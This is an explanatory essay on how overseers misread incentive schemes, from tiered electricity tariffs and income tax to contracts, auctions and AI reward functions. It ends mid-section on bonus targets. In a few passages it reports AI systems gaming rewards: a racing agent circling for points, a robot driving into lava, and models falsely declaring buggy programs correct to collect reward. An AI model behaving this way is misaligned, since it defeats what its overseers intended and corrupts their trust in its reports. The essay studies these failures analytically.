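# When incentive schemes are too complex for their overseers to understand their consequences

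## What does it take to understand an incentive scheme?

An incentive scheme is any rule that ties a payoff to behaviour. Electricity tariffs, income taxes, sales bonuses and auctions are incentive schemes, and so are the reward functions that engineers use to train many AI systems. The agent is the person or AI system whose behaviour determines the payoff. The overseer is whoever is responsible for the scheme's effects, which may be its designer or an auditor, regulator or board that approves it. Overseers choose a scheme for the behaviour they expect it to produce. If it rewards something else, they have a problem, even when every clause is public and nobody breaks a rule. Economists have long studied how consumers and taxpayers misread the price and tax schedules they face, and computer scientists have more recently begun to study how people misread the reward functions they write.

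### Text, payoff and best behaviour

An electricity tariff might charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for the first 500 kWh in a month and 20 cents for every kWh after that. Anyone who can repeat that sentence knows the tariff's text, but knowing the payoff from a given behaviour also takes some arithmetic. A household that uses 600 kWh pays 500 × $0.10 + 100 × $0.20 = $70. Its average price (the total bill divided by the kWh used) is 11.67 cents per kWh, and its marginal price (the price of one more kWh) is 20 cents.

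How much electricity the household should use also depends on what the electricity is worth to it. Suppose that lighting, cooking and refrigeration take 450 kWh a month, worth 30 cents per kWh to the household, and that an electric heater could use up to 150 kWh more, worth 15 cents per kWh. The household does best to give the heater 50 kWh and stop at 500. Going from 500 to 600 kWh would add $20 to the bill for $15 worth of warmth.

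In *Schmeduling*, Liebman and Zeckhauser (2003) describe two ways people misread a schedule with several rates. The first, ironing, is to treat the average rate as if it applied throughout. A household that does this sees an average of 11.67 cents, which is less than 15, and leaves the heater on. The second, spotlighting, is to treat the current rate as if it applied throughout. Early in the month that rate is 10 cents, so a household that does this heats freely and then pays 20 cents per kWh to cook in the last week.

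An overseer needs to know which behaviour earns the most. A regulator who introduced the 20-cent rate to save power may be able to recite the tariff and compute any bill without knowing whether the heater will run.

Someone who can compute the payoffs of a scheme may still not see the best way to behave under it. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested something close to this with 542 people, some recruited online and some students at Cornell. The participants ranked four prizes, and a procedure called deferred acceptance matched them to one. Many cities and hospitals use this procedure to assign school places and medical residencies. It is strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences. One group learned the procedure step by step, and 76 per cent of them worked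 out a full result without error at the first attempt. On questions about whether a different ranking could have served them better, the same group averaged 56 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for people who had learned next to nothing about the procedure.

Another group learned no calculation, only that the other participants' rankings determine a menu of prizes and that each person receives the prize on the menu that he or she ranked highest. They averaged 71 per cent. So a person can know the best behaviour without being able to compute outcomes, or be able to compute outcomes without knowing the best behaviour. These participants were working out their own best move, though, whereas an overseer has to work out other people's.

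Working out which behavior an incentive scheme rewards can also take calculation, even when the scheme is simple. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, uses a toy problem about a sandcastle. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/4, or 1/2 if there is a moat, and an attempt to dig a moat succeeds with probability 1/2. Suppose a robot earns one point if the castle stands after two moves. Trying to build twice is worth 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16 of a point on average. Digging first and then building is worth only 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8, even though a moat doubles the chance that building succeeds.

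The number of plans to compare grows from four with two moves to more than a quadrillion with fifty. Littman and colleagues proved that, in compactly described problems of this sort, evaluating even one given sequence of actions is complete for the complexity class PP, and therefore already hard. Deciding whether a good enough sequence exists adds a search to that evaluation and is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation. These are worst-case results, and many real schemes have enough structure that the best plan is obvious.

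### Rewards, contracts and mechanisms

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error at earning a numerical reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) describes the field's central idea as specifying the system's goal and leaving open how it should behave. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. For example, a warehouse robot might earn 1 point for fetching a parcel from a near shelf or 3 points for fetching one from a far shelf. It can fetch the near parcel at once, the far one takes two steps longer, and the task ends after it fetches either.

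What training tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the far shelf is worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 points, which is more than the near one. With γ = 0.5, it is worth 0.75 points, which is less. A policy is a way of behaving, such as "always go to the far shelf", and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. In this example, changing γ changes the optimal policy even though the reward function stays the same.

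A contract ties payment to results, typically because the payer cannot observe effort. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A contractor's work can have a worthless, middling or good outcome, which the client values at 0, 1 and 7 respectively. Idling costs the contractor nothing and produces the worthless outcome. Moderate effort costs 1 and produces the middling or the good outcome with equal probability. Full effort costs 2 and produces the good outcome with probability 5/6 and the middling one with probability 1/6. The client offers to pay 1 for the middling outcome and 3 for the good one.

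Full effort brings the contractor the highest expected pay, 2.67 against 2 for moderate effort. After costs, however, full effort leaves the contractor only 0.67 and moderate effort leaves 1, so the contractor chooses moderate effort and the client nets 2. If the client removes the payment for the middling outcome, both levels of effort leave the contractor 0.5. Adding a cent to the payment for the good outcome then leads the contractor to choose full effort, and the client nets about 3.5. Few people would guess from the list of payments that paying less for a decent result would get the client more work. Dütting and colleagues remark that optimal contracts are often opaque in this way, and one of their motivating cases is a brand that pays an AI marketing agent by results.

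A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or bids into outcomes and payments. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) gives the example of a bidder who values the object at $40. If the best rival bid is $30, bids of $40 and $50 both win and pay $30. Bidding $50 instead of $40 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $40 and $50, and then the bidder wins at a loss. The auction is strategy-proof, meaning that no bidder can do better than by bidding their true value.

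### Short rules and long ones

People bid badly in second-price auctions even though the rule can be stated in one line. In a 1987 laboratory experiment that Li recounts, at most 20 per cent of second-price auctions ended at the price that truthful bidding would produce. The figure was 76 per cent when the price rose step by step and bidders dropped out, although the best strategy in that format is the same in theory.

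Short reward functions can be hard to understand too. The main reason, according to Ding, is that actions change the situations that come later, so the best strategy under a simple reward can be far from simple. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), researchers combined a deliberately simple reward with varied terrain, and the agents learned to jump, crouch and turn, none of which the reward directly called for. The researchers hoped for behaviour like this, but simple rewards can also have unwelcome consequences. A standard reward for language models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this gives models an incentive to guess when uncertain, which is easy to see once it has been pointed out. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing.

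According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, an engineer can reason about what behavior a rule-based reward encourages, because the reward is a known computation. The experiments of Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, partly support this. Their model inspects a computer program. It can declare the program correct, which earns *b* without any check, or declare it buggy and supply an input on which it fails, which earns *r* if a checker confirms the failure. If the program is buggy, falsely declaring it correct earns *b*, while the honest answer earns *pr* on average, where *p* is the probability that the model's evidence passes the check. Honesty should therefore win when *pr* exceeds *b*.

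No run that started above that line ended in wholesale bluffing. But at *pr* = 3*b* two models called about half of the correct programs buggy, so raising the reward for honesty had made them worse. Below the line, the result depended on how training unfolded. In one condition, a logic task with the same structure, *p* started at 0.66 and *r* was about 1.4 times *b*. A model whose evidence always passed would have earned more by honesty than by bluffing, but three runs ended only 20 to 47 per cent honest. Bluffs had crowded out honest attempts before those attempts could improve enough. The policy that training reaches can differ from the optimal one, so an overseer of a learning system has to consider both. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that these three runs would probably fail, but they needed a model of the training process to do it, because the two payoffs were not enough.

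A long rule, on the other hand, can have an obvious best response. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission completed an auction in which it bought broadcast rights back from television stations. Deciding which stations could share a channel was a computationally hard problem involving up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million interference constraints, and most bidders could not check the algorithms. Li explains that they did not need to. Each station faced an offer that could only fall, and it could quit at any time and stay on the air. Its best strategy was to keep bidding while the offer exceeded the value it placed on staying on the air, and to quit once it did not. An overseer could predict how a sensible station would bid, but could not predict which stations would end up selling without the computers.

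### Who misreads the scheme?

Both agents and overseers can misread a scheme. The household with the heater can illustrate all four combinations, if we assume that the regulator in the lower row also makes the ironing mistake and expects the household to respond to its average price.

| | Household responds to the marginal price | Household irons |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator knows what the tariff rewards** | Expects 500 kWh, gets 500 | Gets 600 kWh, and foresees it only by allowing for ironing |
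| **Regulator irons** | Expects 600 kWh and $70, gets 500 kWh and $50 | Expects 600 kWh, gets 600, by accident |

When neither side misreads, the tariff does what the regulator thought it would, and any disappointment comes from having wanted the wrong thing.

An overseer who knows about an agent's mistake can anticipate its effects. Liebman and Zeckhauser analyse schedule setters who take consumers' errors into account. They show that when rates rise with use, ironing makes possible outcomes that are better for everyone than those with perfectly rational consumers, though the setter will not necessarily choose them. Some setters presumably prefer to profit from the confusion, and Liebman and Zeckhauser give the example of mobile phone plans whose rates jump after a monthly allowance.

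If only the overseer misunderstands the scheme, the agent finds behaviour that the overseer did not foresee. For the regulator, this means a $20 budget shortfall for each such household. The same worry is familiar in AI. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who writes a robot's reward function with grass and dirt paths in mind. The function is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she wants, and it works on grass and dirt. But when the robot reaches lava, which the function does not penalise, it drives straight in. The robot has optimised its reward correctly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the designer as the one with limited foresight. Researchers use the term reward hacking when an agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not want, as when a racing boat in a video game circles for points and never finishes the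 race.

Errors are hardest to notice when the overseer and the participant both make them. The ironing regulator's forecast for the ironing household will keep coming true until somebody installs a thermostat that can do the calculation. Something similar may have happened in the American clearinghouse that assigns medical graduates to hospitals. Before economists reformed it, its administrators told applicants that ranking hospitals honestly was in their best interest. Li notes that this was false and, as far as he knows, a genuine mistake. Applicants who believed the claim made the same mistake, and their honest rankings gave the administrators no reason to doubt it.

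### From consumers' errors to overseers' errors

Liebman and Zeckhauser list nine conditions under which they expect people to misread prices. Some are features of the schedule itself, such as several rates or frequent revisions. Others involve a remote link between choice and payoff, as when one bill covers hundreds of small decisions. Still others involve surroundings that make it hard to learn from experience. Much of this could describe the training of an AI system, where one score may cover a long series of actions and engineers revise the reward between runs. It is easy to infer that if people misread complicated schedules when their own money is at stake, the people who design and audit incentives for AI systems will misread those incentives too.

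Expertise may not protect against such errors. Liebman and Zeckhauser observe that even economists writing professional papers struggle to compute how much of an extra dollar of earnings American welfare recipients lose to taxes and reduced benefits. One set of estimates ran from 15 to 40 per cent, and another found rates of 75 per cent or more.

The inference from consumers to overseers is uncertain because their tasks and resources differ. A consumer chooses for one household, while an overseer has to predict what another agent will do, possibly a machine that can try millions of variations. The overseer also has more time, software and colleagues, and can often run the agent and watch what it does. How far the inference holds depends largely on why consumers make mistakes. If they misread a tariff because doing the sum isn't worth their time, their mistakes are weak evidence about a professional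 whose job is to do it. But if the best behaviour is hard to work out, the professional may face the same difficulty in a much larger problem.

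## How do people misread complex prices and taxes?

People who "iron" use an average price for a decision that depends on the price of the next unit. The average is easy to calculate by dividing a bill by a quantity. Liebman and Zeckhauser give the example of someone who earns $80,000 and pays $16,005 in income tax. The tax is 20 per cent of the income, but the rate on the next dollar is 30 per cent. Someone who irons thinks an extra shift leaves them 80 cents of each dollar, when it leaves 70. A household makes the same mistake when it calculates from a $300 gas bill that a therm costs 60 cents and uses that price to set the thermostat, although the last therm cost 89 cents.

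When prices fall with quantity, ironing makes people buy too little. An online printer charged 82 cents per card for 100 holiday cards and 69 cents per card for 200, so the second hundred cost only 56 cents each. Liebman and Zeckhauser suspect that most customers thought the extra cards cost 69 cents each, and that the printer lost sales as a result.

Liebman and Zeckhauser first described spotlighting as a mistake about time, in which people respond to the immediate price and overlook later costs. A patient who has set aside a fixed sum for the year's medical costs treats care in January as free, although the money will run out before December and any extra visit will then cost the full price. Liebman and Zeckhauser connect this to experiments by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, in which volunteers earned pennies by pressing one of two keys. The right key always delivered a penny two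 seconds sooner than the left, but the more often a person had pressed it in the last ten choices, the longer both keys took. Pressing only the left key earned the most, yet almost everyone pressed only the right. Pigeons on a comparable schedule settled near the lowest payoff available, so a dislike of arithmetic can't be the only reason for choosing the immediate reward.

### A formula for the perceived price

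Ito (2014), in *Do Consumers Respond to Marginal or Average Price*, put several possible readings of a tariff into one formula. Let *x* be a household's consumption and *p*(*x*) the price of one more unit at that point. The price the household perceives is a weighted average of the prices around *x*:

$$\tilde p(x) = \int p(x+\varepsilon)\,w(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon, \qquad \int w(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = 1$$

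The function *w* gives the weight that the household puts on the price at a distance ε from its own consumption. The household in the earlier example uses 600 kWh, and the price rises from 10 to 20 cents at 500. If all the weight lies at ε = 0, the household perceives the marginal price, 20 cents. If it gives equal weight to every unit from the first to the 600th, it perceives the average price, 5/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 20 = 11.67 cents.

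A rational household may perceive something in between, because it does not know in advance how cold the month will be. Suppose it expects to use between 450 and 750 kWh, with every amount equally likely. It has a one-in-six chance of finishing in the cheap block, so its expected marginal price is 18.33 cents. To show that people misread a tariff, researchers first have to rule out this uncertainty as the explanation.

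A household that cuts its use from 600 to 500 kWh saves $20, but if it irons, it expects to save only $11.67, which is 100 kWh at the average price of 11.67 cents. Some people make a different mistake and believe that once they pass 500 kWh, the 20-cent rate applies to every unit, including the first. They think that 600 kWh costs $120 and 500 kWh costs $50, so they expect to save $70, or 70 cents per kWh, which no weighted average of 10 and 20 cents can produce.

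Economists call a point where the rate rises a kink, and a point where the whole bill jumps a notch. People who make this last error mistake a kink for a notch, but their behaviour can still look sensible. If the household's electric heater provides warmth worth 15 cents per kWh, they switch it off at 500 kWh, as someone who understood the tariff would. The error does harm only if the warmth is worth more than the 20 cents per kWh it costs. At 25 cents per kWh, the last 100 kWh would bring $25 of warmth for $20, but they go without it because they think it would cost $70.

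### Two sides of a utility border

To find out which price people respond to, a researcher must compare similar households that face different price schedules. Ito found such households in Orange County, California, where the boundary between the service areas of two electricity companies, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, runs through six cities. The companies drew the boundary in the 1940s, decades before the cities set their limits, and residents cannot choose their supplier. Ito obtained monthly bills for 40,729 households from 1999 to 2007. During 2001 both companies moved to tariffs with five rates, which they changed at different times.

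If people respond to the marginal price, many who would otherwise have gone slightly over a threshold will stop at it, and bills will cluster there, which economists call bunching. At one of Edison's thresholds in 2007, the price of a kWh rose by more than 80 per cent, yet the distribution of consumption was as smooth there as in 1999, when the tariff was nearly flat. Ito found no bunching in any year at either company.

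These households did respond to prices, but to the average price rather than the marginal one. In 2002, 2003 and 2007, San Diego's marginal price for households in the fourth tier was lower relative to Edison's than it had been in 1999, while its average price was higher. San Diego's customers cut their use relative to their neighbours, which makes sense only if they were responding to the average price. Over the whole period, with both prices in the same regression, a 1 per cent rise in the average price reduced use by about 0.05 per cent, and the marginal price had no detectable effect. Assuming that households could predict their own use to within about 20 per cent, the expected marginal price explained their use no better.

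Ito then estimated the weights in the formula from the data. About 91 per cent of the weight fell on prices for consumption below the household's current level, and it was spread almost evenly across them. If households had been responding to uncertainty about the weather, half the weight would have fallen on each side of their current consumption. The estimated perceived price was almost equal to the average price, and people reacted mainly to previous months' bills.

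If people respond to the average price, fixed charges and credits should also affect how much they use. A 2009 American climate bill proposed passing the value of free emission permits to electricity customers as a fixed credit, on the theory that this would preserve their incentive to save electricity. Ito pointed out that customers who respond to the average price would treat the credit as a lower price and use more electricity.

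*Designing Better Policies for Water Pricing* (Inter-American Development Bank, 2025) describes a later, direct test using Brazilian water bills. Small users pay a fixed fee and nothing for an extra cubic metre. When the fee went up, these households used less water, although using less saved them no money. The higher fee left them poorer, which might explain small cuts in other spending, but not in their use of water that was free at the margin. A chart in the Bank's *Responden los consumidores al precio medio o marginal* also shows no bunching of bills at the thresholds of 10, 20, 30 and 50 cubic metres.

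### A new tariff in British Columbia

Evidence from British Columbia seems at first to contradict the evidence from California. In October 2008 the provincial utility, BC Hydro, replaced its flat rate with a two-step tariff. New Westminster, a city near Vancouver that sets its own electricity rates, kept the flat rate, so some households faced different rates from their neighbours across the street. *Misunderstanding nonlinear prices* (Shaffer, 2020) compared 34,592 households in and around the city from 2005 to 2013. In 2009 bills did bunch at BC Hydro's threshold, about 22 kWh a day. When Shaffer ran the same kind of regression as Ito, consumption responded to the marginal price, not the average price.

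The contradiction weakened once Shaffer sorted households by their use before the change. Households just above the threshold cut their use sharply, but heavier users, who faced the same higher marginal price, did not. If households had responded to the marginal price, both groups would have cut back. If they had responded to the average price, those just above the threshold would have cut back less, because the average price barely changes there.

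Shaffer therefore simulated three types of household. One type responded to the marginal price and another to the average price. The third, which Shaffer calls confused, believed that the higher rate applied to all its consumption and tried to stay below the threshold. The mix that came closest to the real pattern was 85 per cent average-price, 7 per cent marginal-price and 8 per cent confused households. When he ran the standard tests on this simulated population, they wrongly indicated that people were responding to the marginal price.

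The estimated shares depend on which types the model includes. Without the confused type, the best estimate was that 83 per cent of households responded to the marginal price, but the model fitted the data much less well. Shaffer's confidence interval for the confused share, 7.4 to 8.6 per cent, allows for random variation but not for other misunderstandings people might have. The confused belief is common. In a survey in Kyrgyzstan that Shaffer cites, 42 per cent of households thought that a new tariff's higher rate would apply to everything they used, and only 24 per cent understood it correctly. In the United States, about a third of respondents to a 2024 Tax Foundation survey thought that their top tax rate applied to all their earnings, according to News 9's *Do you know what you pay in taxes*. Far fewer households in British Columbia behaved as if they held such a belief, perhaps because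 most of them were far from the threshold or never thought about it.

Tapie and Ale (2025) report another apparent response to marginal price that disappeared on further analysis. A reform in Argentina limited subsidised electricity for poorer households to 350 kWh a month and charged the full tariff above that. Heavy users seemed to cut their December consumption by about 75 kWh, but Tapie and Ale found no reduction once they added unsubsidised households as a further comparison group. The households closest to the limit had hardly adjusted.

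*Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive despite ninety years of technological change* (2026), a meta-analysis, pools the estimates of many earlier studies. It finds almost no difference in estimated responsiveness between studies that use average prices and studies that use marginal prices. This might suggest that people don't notice only the average price, but it is weak evidence about which price a given household has in mind, because the studies cover different places and tariffs, and the two prices are the same where the tariff is flat.

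### Paid guesses about income tax

Researchers who study electricity bills have to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. In *Measuring “Schmeduling”*, Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2016) asked about beliefs directly. In spring 2015 they recruited an approximately representative sample of US taxpayers and analysed the answers of 4,197 of them. Each person estimated the federal income tax of "Fred", a fictional taxpayer much like themselves, at 16 different incomes. The researchers picked one of each person's answers at random and paid a dollar if it was within $100 of the correct amount.

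The design works because ironing gives people a wrong picture of the whole schedule, and the picture depends on their own income. Write *T*(*z*) for the true tax on an income *z*, and *z*\* for the person's own income. Someone who irons believes that the tax on *z* is

$$\tilde T(z) = \frac{T(z^*)}{z^*}\,z$$

This is a straight line from zero through the person's own income and tax. It overstates the tax of people who earn less and understates the tax of people who earn more. The line gets steeper as the person's own income rises. A general belief that taxes are high, or that the rich are taxed lightly, wouldn't shift with the person's income in this way.

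Respondents' errors followed the ironing pattern. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky estimate that 43 per cent of taxpayers iron, but the standard error is nearly 10 points and the estimate drops to 29 per cent without the questions about very high incomes, so the exact share is uncertain. Within their own tax bracket, people thought that tax rose with income only 81 per cent as fast as it does. A model in which 43 per cent iron and everyone else is right reproduces that figure almost exactly. It still does so when Rees-Jones and Taubinsky estimate the ironing share without using answers about respondents' own brackets.

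A second experiment tested whether people act on such beliefs. Its 3,130 online participants chose between 20 cents more in a taxed account and smaller sums in an untaxed one. Someone who switches to the untaxed account once it offers 16 cents believes the extra money is taxed at 20 per cent. Each participant received one of 54 tax schedules at random, so average and marginal rates varied independently. The choices imply that 35 per cent used the average rate, 9 per cent used the marginal rate, and the rest responded to neither.

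Ironing cannot explain every mistake about tax. When tax rates rise with income, people who iron underestimate their marginal rate. *Tax Misperceptions and Labor Supply* (Harms and Non, 2026) reports that in a survey of about 2,000 Dutch adults, high earners tended to underestimate their marginal rate slightly, but people on low incomes, on average, greatly overestimated theirs. An American survey that Rees-Jones and Taubinsky mention showed a similar split, with people overestimating their rate if their income was below $50,000 and underestimating it if their income was higher.

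### Three meanings of spotlighting

Rees-Jones and Taubinsky found no sign of spotlighting. They estimated its frequency at −2 per cent, which is not statistically different from zero. Yet Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, report what they call the first empirical evidence consistent with it. They studied the Social Security Earnings Test, which reduces the benefits of Americans who claim a pension early and earn above a threshold. Claimants' earnings bunched below the threshold in a way that rational responses could not explain.

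Most of the conflict comes from the definitions. For Rees-Jones and Taubinsky, a spotlighter knows the correct tax at his or her own income and extends the current marginal rate in both directions:

$$\tilde T(z) = T(z^*) + T'(z^*)(z - z^*)$$

Such a person knows the tax on the next dollar and is wrong only about the tax at incomes far from their own. In Gelber and colleagues' version, people think the local rate applies to the whole schedule and therefore mistake a kink for a notch. Shaffer's confused households make the same mistake. Liebman and Zeckhauser's patient, who treats January's price as the price for the year, makes a different one. The table shows each definition applied to a household that uses 600 kWh under the 10/20-cent tariff.

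| Reading of the tariff | What the household thinks 300 kWh would cost | What it expects to save by using 500 kWh instead of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $30 | $20 |
| Ironing | $35 | $11.67 |
| Spotlighting on today's price, early in the month | $30 | $10 |
| Spotlighting from the correct bill at 600 kWh | $10 | $20 |
| Top rate on every unit once over the threshold | $30 | $70 |

The second tax experiment could not have detected spotlighters, as Rees-Jones and Taubinsky define them, because spotlighters make the same choice about an extra 20 cents as people who understand the schedule. The survey could have detected them but did not. However, it would not have counted people who mistake kinks for notches as spotlighters. These people overstate the tax on every income above the first threshold, regardless of their own income, and the statistical model puts errors of that kind into a residual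 category. The residual showed that people overestimated tax over most of the income range. Mistaking kinks for notches may explain part of this, although Rees-Jones and Taubinsky warn that some respondents may have included state or payroll taxes.

There is fairly good evidence that a minority of people see notches where there are none, but hardly any that some people know their own marginal rate and wrongly assume that everyone else faces it too. Neither tax study settles the separate question of the mistake about time.

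### Saving effort or misunderstanding?

The size of the losses helps to distinguish confusion from a reasonable decision to save effort. Shaffer estimates that a household in British Columbia that responds to the average price loses about 50 cents a year, which is too little to justify studying the tariff. The confused households lose about $58 a year each, roughly 10 per cent of what they spend on electricity, and Shaffer argues that a reasonable decision to save effort cannot explain a loss that large. The average loss across all households is about $5, under 1 per cent of spending, so an overseer who looked only at averages would miss the confused households' losses.

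In Rees-Jones and Taubinsky's second experiment, using the tax table took almost no effort. It was one click away, and working out the tax on 20 cents from it was no harder than applying the average rate. Only 46 per cent clicked, and those who did were, if anything, more likely to iron than those who didn't. Schedules with five brackets produced no more ironing than schedules with two. The choices involved only a few cents, so indifference may still have played a part, but ironing looks more like a habit of thought than a deliberate way to save time.

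People might also have trouble thinking at the margin in their jobs. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky point to research on managers who struggle to do so when they set product prices, even though the stakes are high. But Liebman and Zeckhauser cite a 1957 study in which British solicitors and accountants did know their marginal tax rates. Familiarity with a schedule seems to help, but an overseer introducing a new schedule doesn't have that familiarity.

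### What experience corrects

Bunching in British Columbia faded. Shaffer measures bunching by the responsiveness to price that it would imply, which fell from 0.048 in 2009 to 0.020 in 2013. Shaffer takes this as suggestive evidence that confused households were learning. They apparently learned to respond to the average price, because households that were coming to understand the marginal price would have kept bunching.

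The monthly bill may explain why learning stopped there. A household that expects to pay $120 for 600 kWh can see that it was wrong when the bill is $70. A household that irons expects the $70 bill it gets, so it would discover its mistake only by comparing two months with different consumption and noticing that the bill fell by $20 instead of $11.67, despite changes in the weather and perhaps in the rates. Liebman and Zeckhauser doubt that many people make such comparisons.

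People do sometimes know their marginal rate. Many tenants in American public housing, for example, know that their rent will rise by 30 per cent of any increase in earnings. The rate has been the same for years, it applies to all the tenants, and the effect of a pay rise shows up within a month or two. A tax credit for low-paid workers shrinks as their earnings rise, but it arrives once a year with the tax refund, and recipients generally don't know that it shrinks.

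However, people can know their marginal price without acting on it. In BC Hydro's survey, half the customers knew that the tariff had two steps, and 57 per cent of those, or about 28 per cent of all customers, could identify their marginal price. Shaffer found only 7 per cent who behaved accordingly. In Kyrgyzstan, by contrast, the households that understood the new tariff best cut their consumption most, according to *Price perception and electricity demand with nonlinear tariffs* (McRae and Meeks, 2016), though people who care about their electricity use may also be the ones who study the tariff.

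### The savings that regulators expected

Regulators usually adopt tariffs whose unit price rises with use to save energy without raising the average bill. The British Columbia regulator approved BC Hydro's tariff in 2008 as in the public interest. The utility set the upper rate at the cost of new supply and lowered the first rate so that total revenue would stay the same. In theory, heavy users would see the higher price and cut back.

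A small example shows how ironing defeats this plan. Suppose that one household uses 300 kWh a month and another uses 900. Under the 10/20-cent tariff they pay $30 and $130. A flat rate of 13.33 cents would bring in the same $160. Assume that each household uses 1 per cent less for every 10 per cent rise in the price it perceives, and compare the two-step tariff with the flat rate:

- If both respond to the marginal price, the light user sees a price 25 per cent lower and uses 7.5 kWh more, while the heavy user sees a price 50 per cent higher and uses 45 kWh less. Together they save 37.5 kWh, about 3 per cent.
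- If both respond to the average price, the light user again uses 7.5 kWh more. The heavy user's average price is only 8.3 per cent higher, so this household uses 7.5 kWh less. Together they save nothing.

The two responses cancel because the tariffs raise the same revenue. The light user's bill falls by as much as the heavy user's rises, so households that look only at the total react to gains and losses of equal size. With more realistic demand curves, consumption rises slightly. Ito calculated that Edison's five-step tariff of 2007 would have cut total use by 2.33 per cent compared with a flat rate if customers had responded to the marginal price. Because they responded to the average price, it raised use by 0.27 per cent.

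Shaffer made a similar comparison between BC Hydro's customers and New Westminster, which had kept the flat rate. Consumption was 0.2 per cent higher under the two-step tariff than under the flat rate. It would have been 0.9 per cent lower if everyone had responded to the marginal price, and 1.05 per cent higher if everyone had responded to the average price. So confused households, by overreacting near the threshold, produced most of whatever conservation the tariff achieved, and that conservation would shrink as they learned. Shaffer concludes that a flat rate would save about 1 per cent more electricity in the long run.

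That last figure may be somewhat too favourable to the flat rate. After the change, the average price on a bill was 7.75 cents per kWh in New Westminster and 6.94 cents among BC Hydro's customers, so some of the saving in New Westminster could come from its rate being higher rather than flat. Ito's calculation avoids this problem by holding the utility's profit constant, and its result also favours the flat rate, though by a smaller margin.

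In the first year of BC Hydro's tariff, customers' electricity use bunched at the threshold, and a regression suggested that they were responding to the marginal price. Anyone who judged the tariff by that year could reasonably have reported that it was working as designed.

### Schedules designed for people who iron

In the textbook case, where customers respond to the marginal price, a monopolist typically offers quantity discounts, and the keenest customers buy the efficient amount. *Nonlinear Pricing with Average-Price Bias* (Martimort and Stole, 2020) shows that when customers respond to the average price instead, the monopolist typically charges more per unit for larger quantities, and the keenest customers buy less than that amount.

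A rational customer buys until the value of one more unit equals its marginal price, *P*′(*q*), where *P*(*q*) is the total charge for *q* units. A customer who irons stops when that value equals the average price, *P*(*q*)/*q*. Suppose a product costs $2 a unit to supply and has two customers. The keen customer's value for one more unit starts at $10 and the other's starts at $6, and both values fall steadily by $1 per unit.

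If both customers iron, the seller makes the most profit with a tariff whose average price per unit is $2 plus $1 for each unit bought. The keen customer buys four units for $24, and the other buys two for $8. The keen customer stops at four because another unit is worth $6 to them and they take the average price of $6 to be the price of another unit, though the marginal price is already $10. In effect, the seller charges the keen customer $6 a unit and the other $4, even though both face the same published tariff. The seller's profit is $20, and the customers together get $10 more in value than they pay.

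If both customers are rational, the seller can do better by offering only a package of eight units for $48, which is what it is worth to the keen customer. The profit is $32, the other customer buys nothing, and neither customer gains anything. In this example the seller earns more when customers understand prices, and the customers are better off misunderstanding them. Martimort and Stole show that whether a monopolist gains from the bias depends on tastes and costs, so the result can reverse when these are different.

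Ho (2022), in *Nonlinear pricing, biased consumers, and regulatory policy*, solved the same problem for a regulator who wants to maximize total welfare but has to cover the utility's fixed costs. When customers iron, the best tariff again charges heavier users more per unit. It also serves everyone who would buy at a price equal to marginal cost, whereas the best tariff for rational customers excludes some of them. In one of Ho's examples, total welfare is the same with both kinds of customer, and in another it is higher with customers who iron. Helping people understand their bills could therefore do harm if the regulator has designed the tariff around their mistake.

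This doesn't contradict the case for flat rates, because Ito and Shaffer studied how people respond to tariffs that regulators had designed for conservation, while Ho lets the regulator design a new tariff with other aims. Even under Edison's existing tariff, ironing can make power use more or less efficient. Ito finds that if power costs society less than 21 cents per kWh, including pollution, ironing reduces the waste that the tariff causes, because rates above the cost discourage heavy users less. If power costs society more than 21 cents, ironing increases the waste.

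With income tax the benefit is clearer. People who iron, or treat their average tax rate as their marginal rate, underestimate the tax on extra earnings, so in the standard model they work more and pay more tax than they would if they understood the schedule. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky estimate that ironing is worth as much to the United States as a 2.3 per cent windfall in government revenue, or about $32 billion in income tax at the time of their survey. A flat tax would eliminate that gain, because under a single rate on all income the average and marginal rates are the same.

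## Does complexity stop agents from exploiting a scheme?

An employer can profit when workers misread a scheme, much as a tax authority does. Some bonus plans unintentionally reward working slowly, and workers who don't notice this keep working at full speed. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025) tested whether complexity keeps workers from noticing such an incentive. They call a feature of a scheme opaque when workers don't take it into account.

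### How a target can reward slowness

A warehouse might pay a packer a monthly bonus of $100 times her speed divided by a target speed. This month's target is 100 items an hour. Next month's will be the average of her speed this month and the warehouse's usual speed, which is also 100. If she works at 110 this month, her bonus rises from $100 to $110. But next month's target rises to 105, so if she returns to a speed of 100, she earns only $95.24. Over the two months, the extra effort brings her $5.24, about half of the $10 it seemed to bring.

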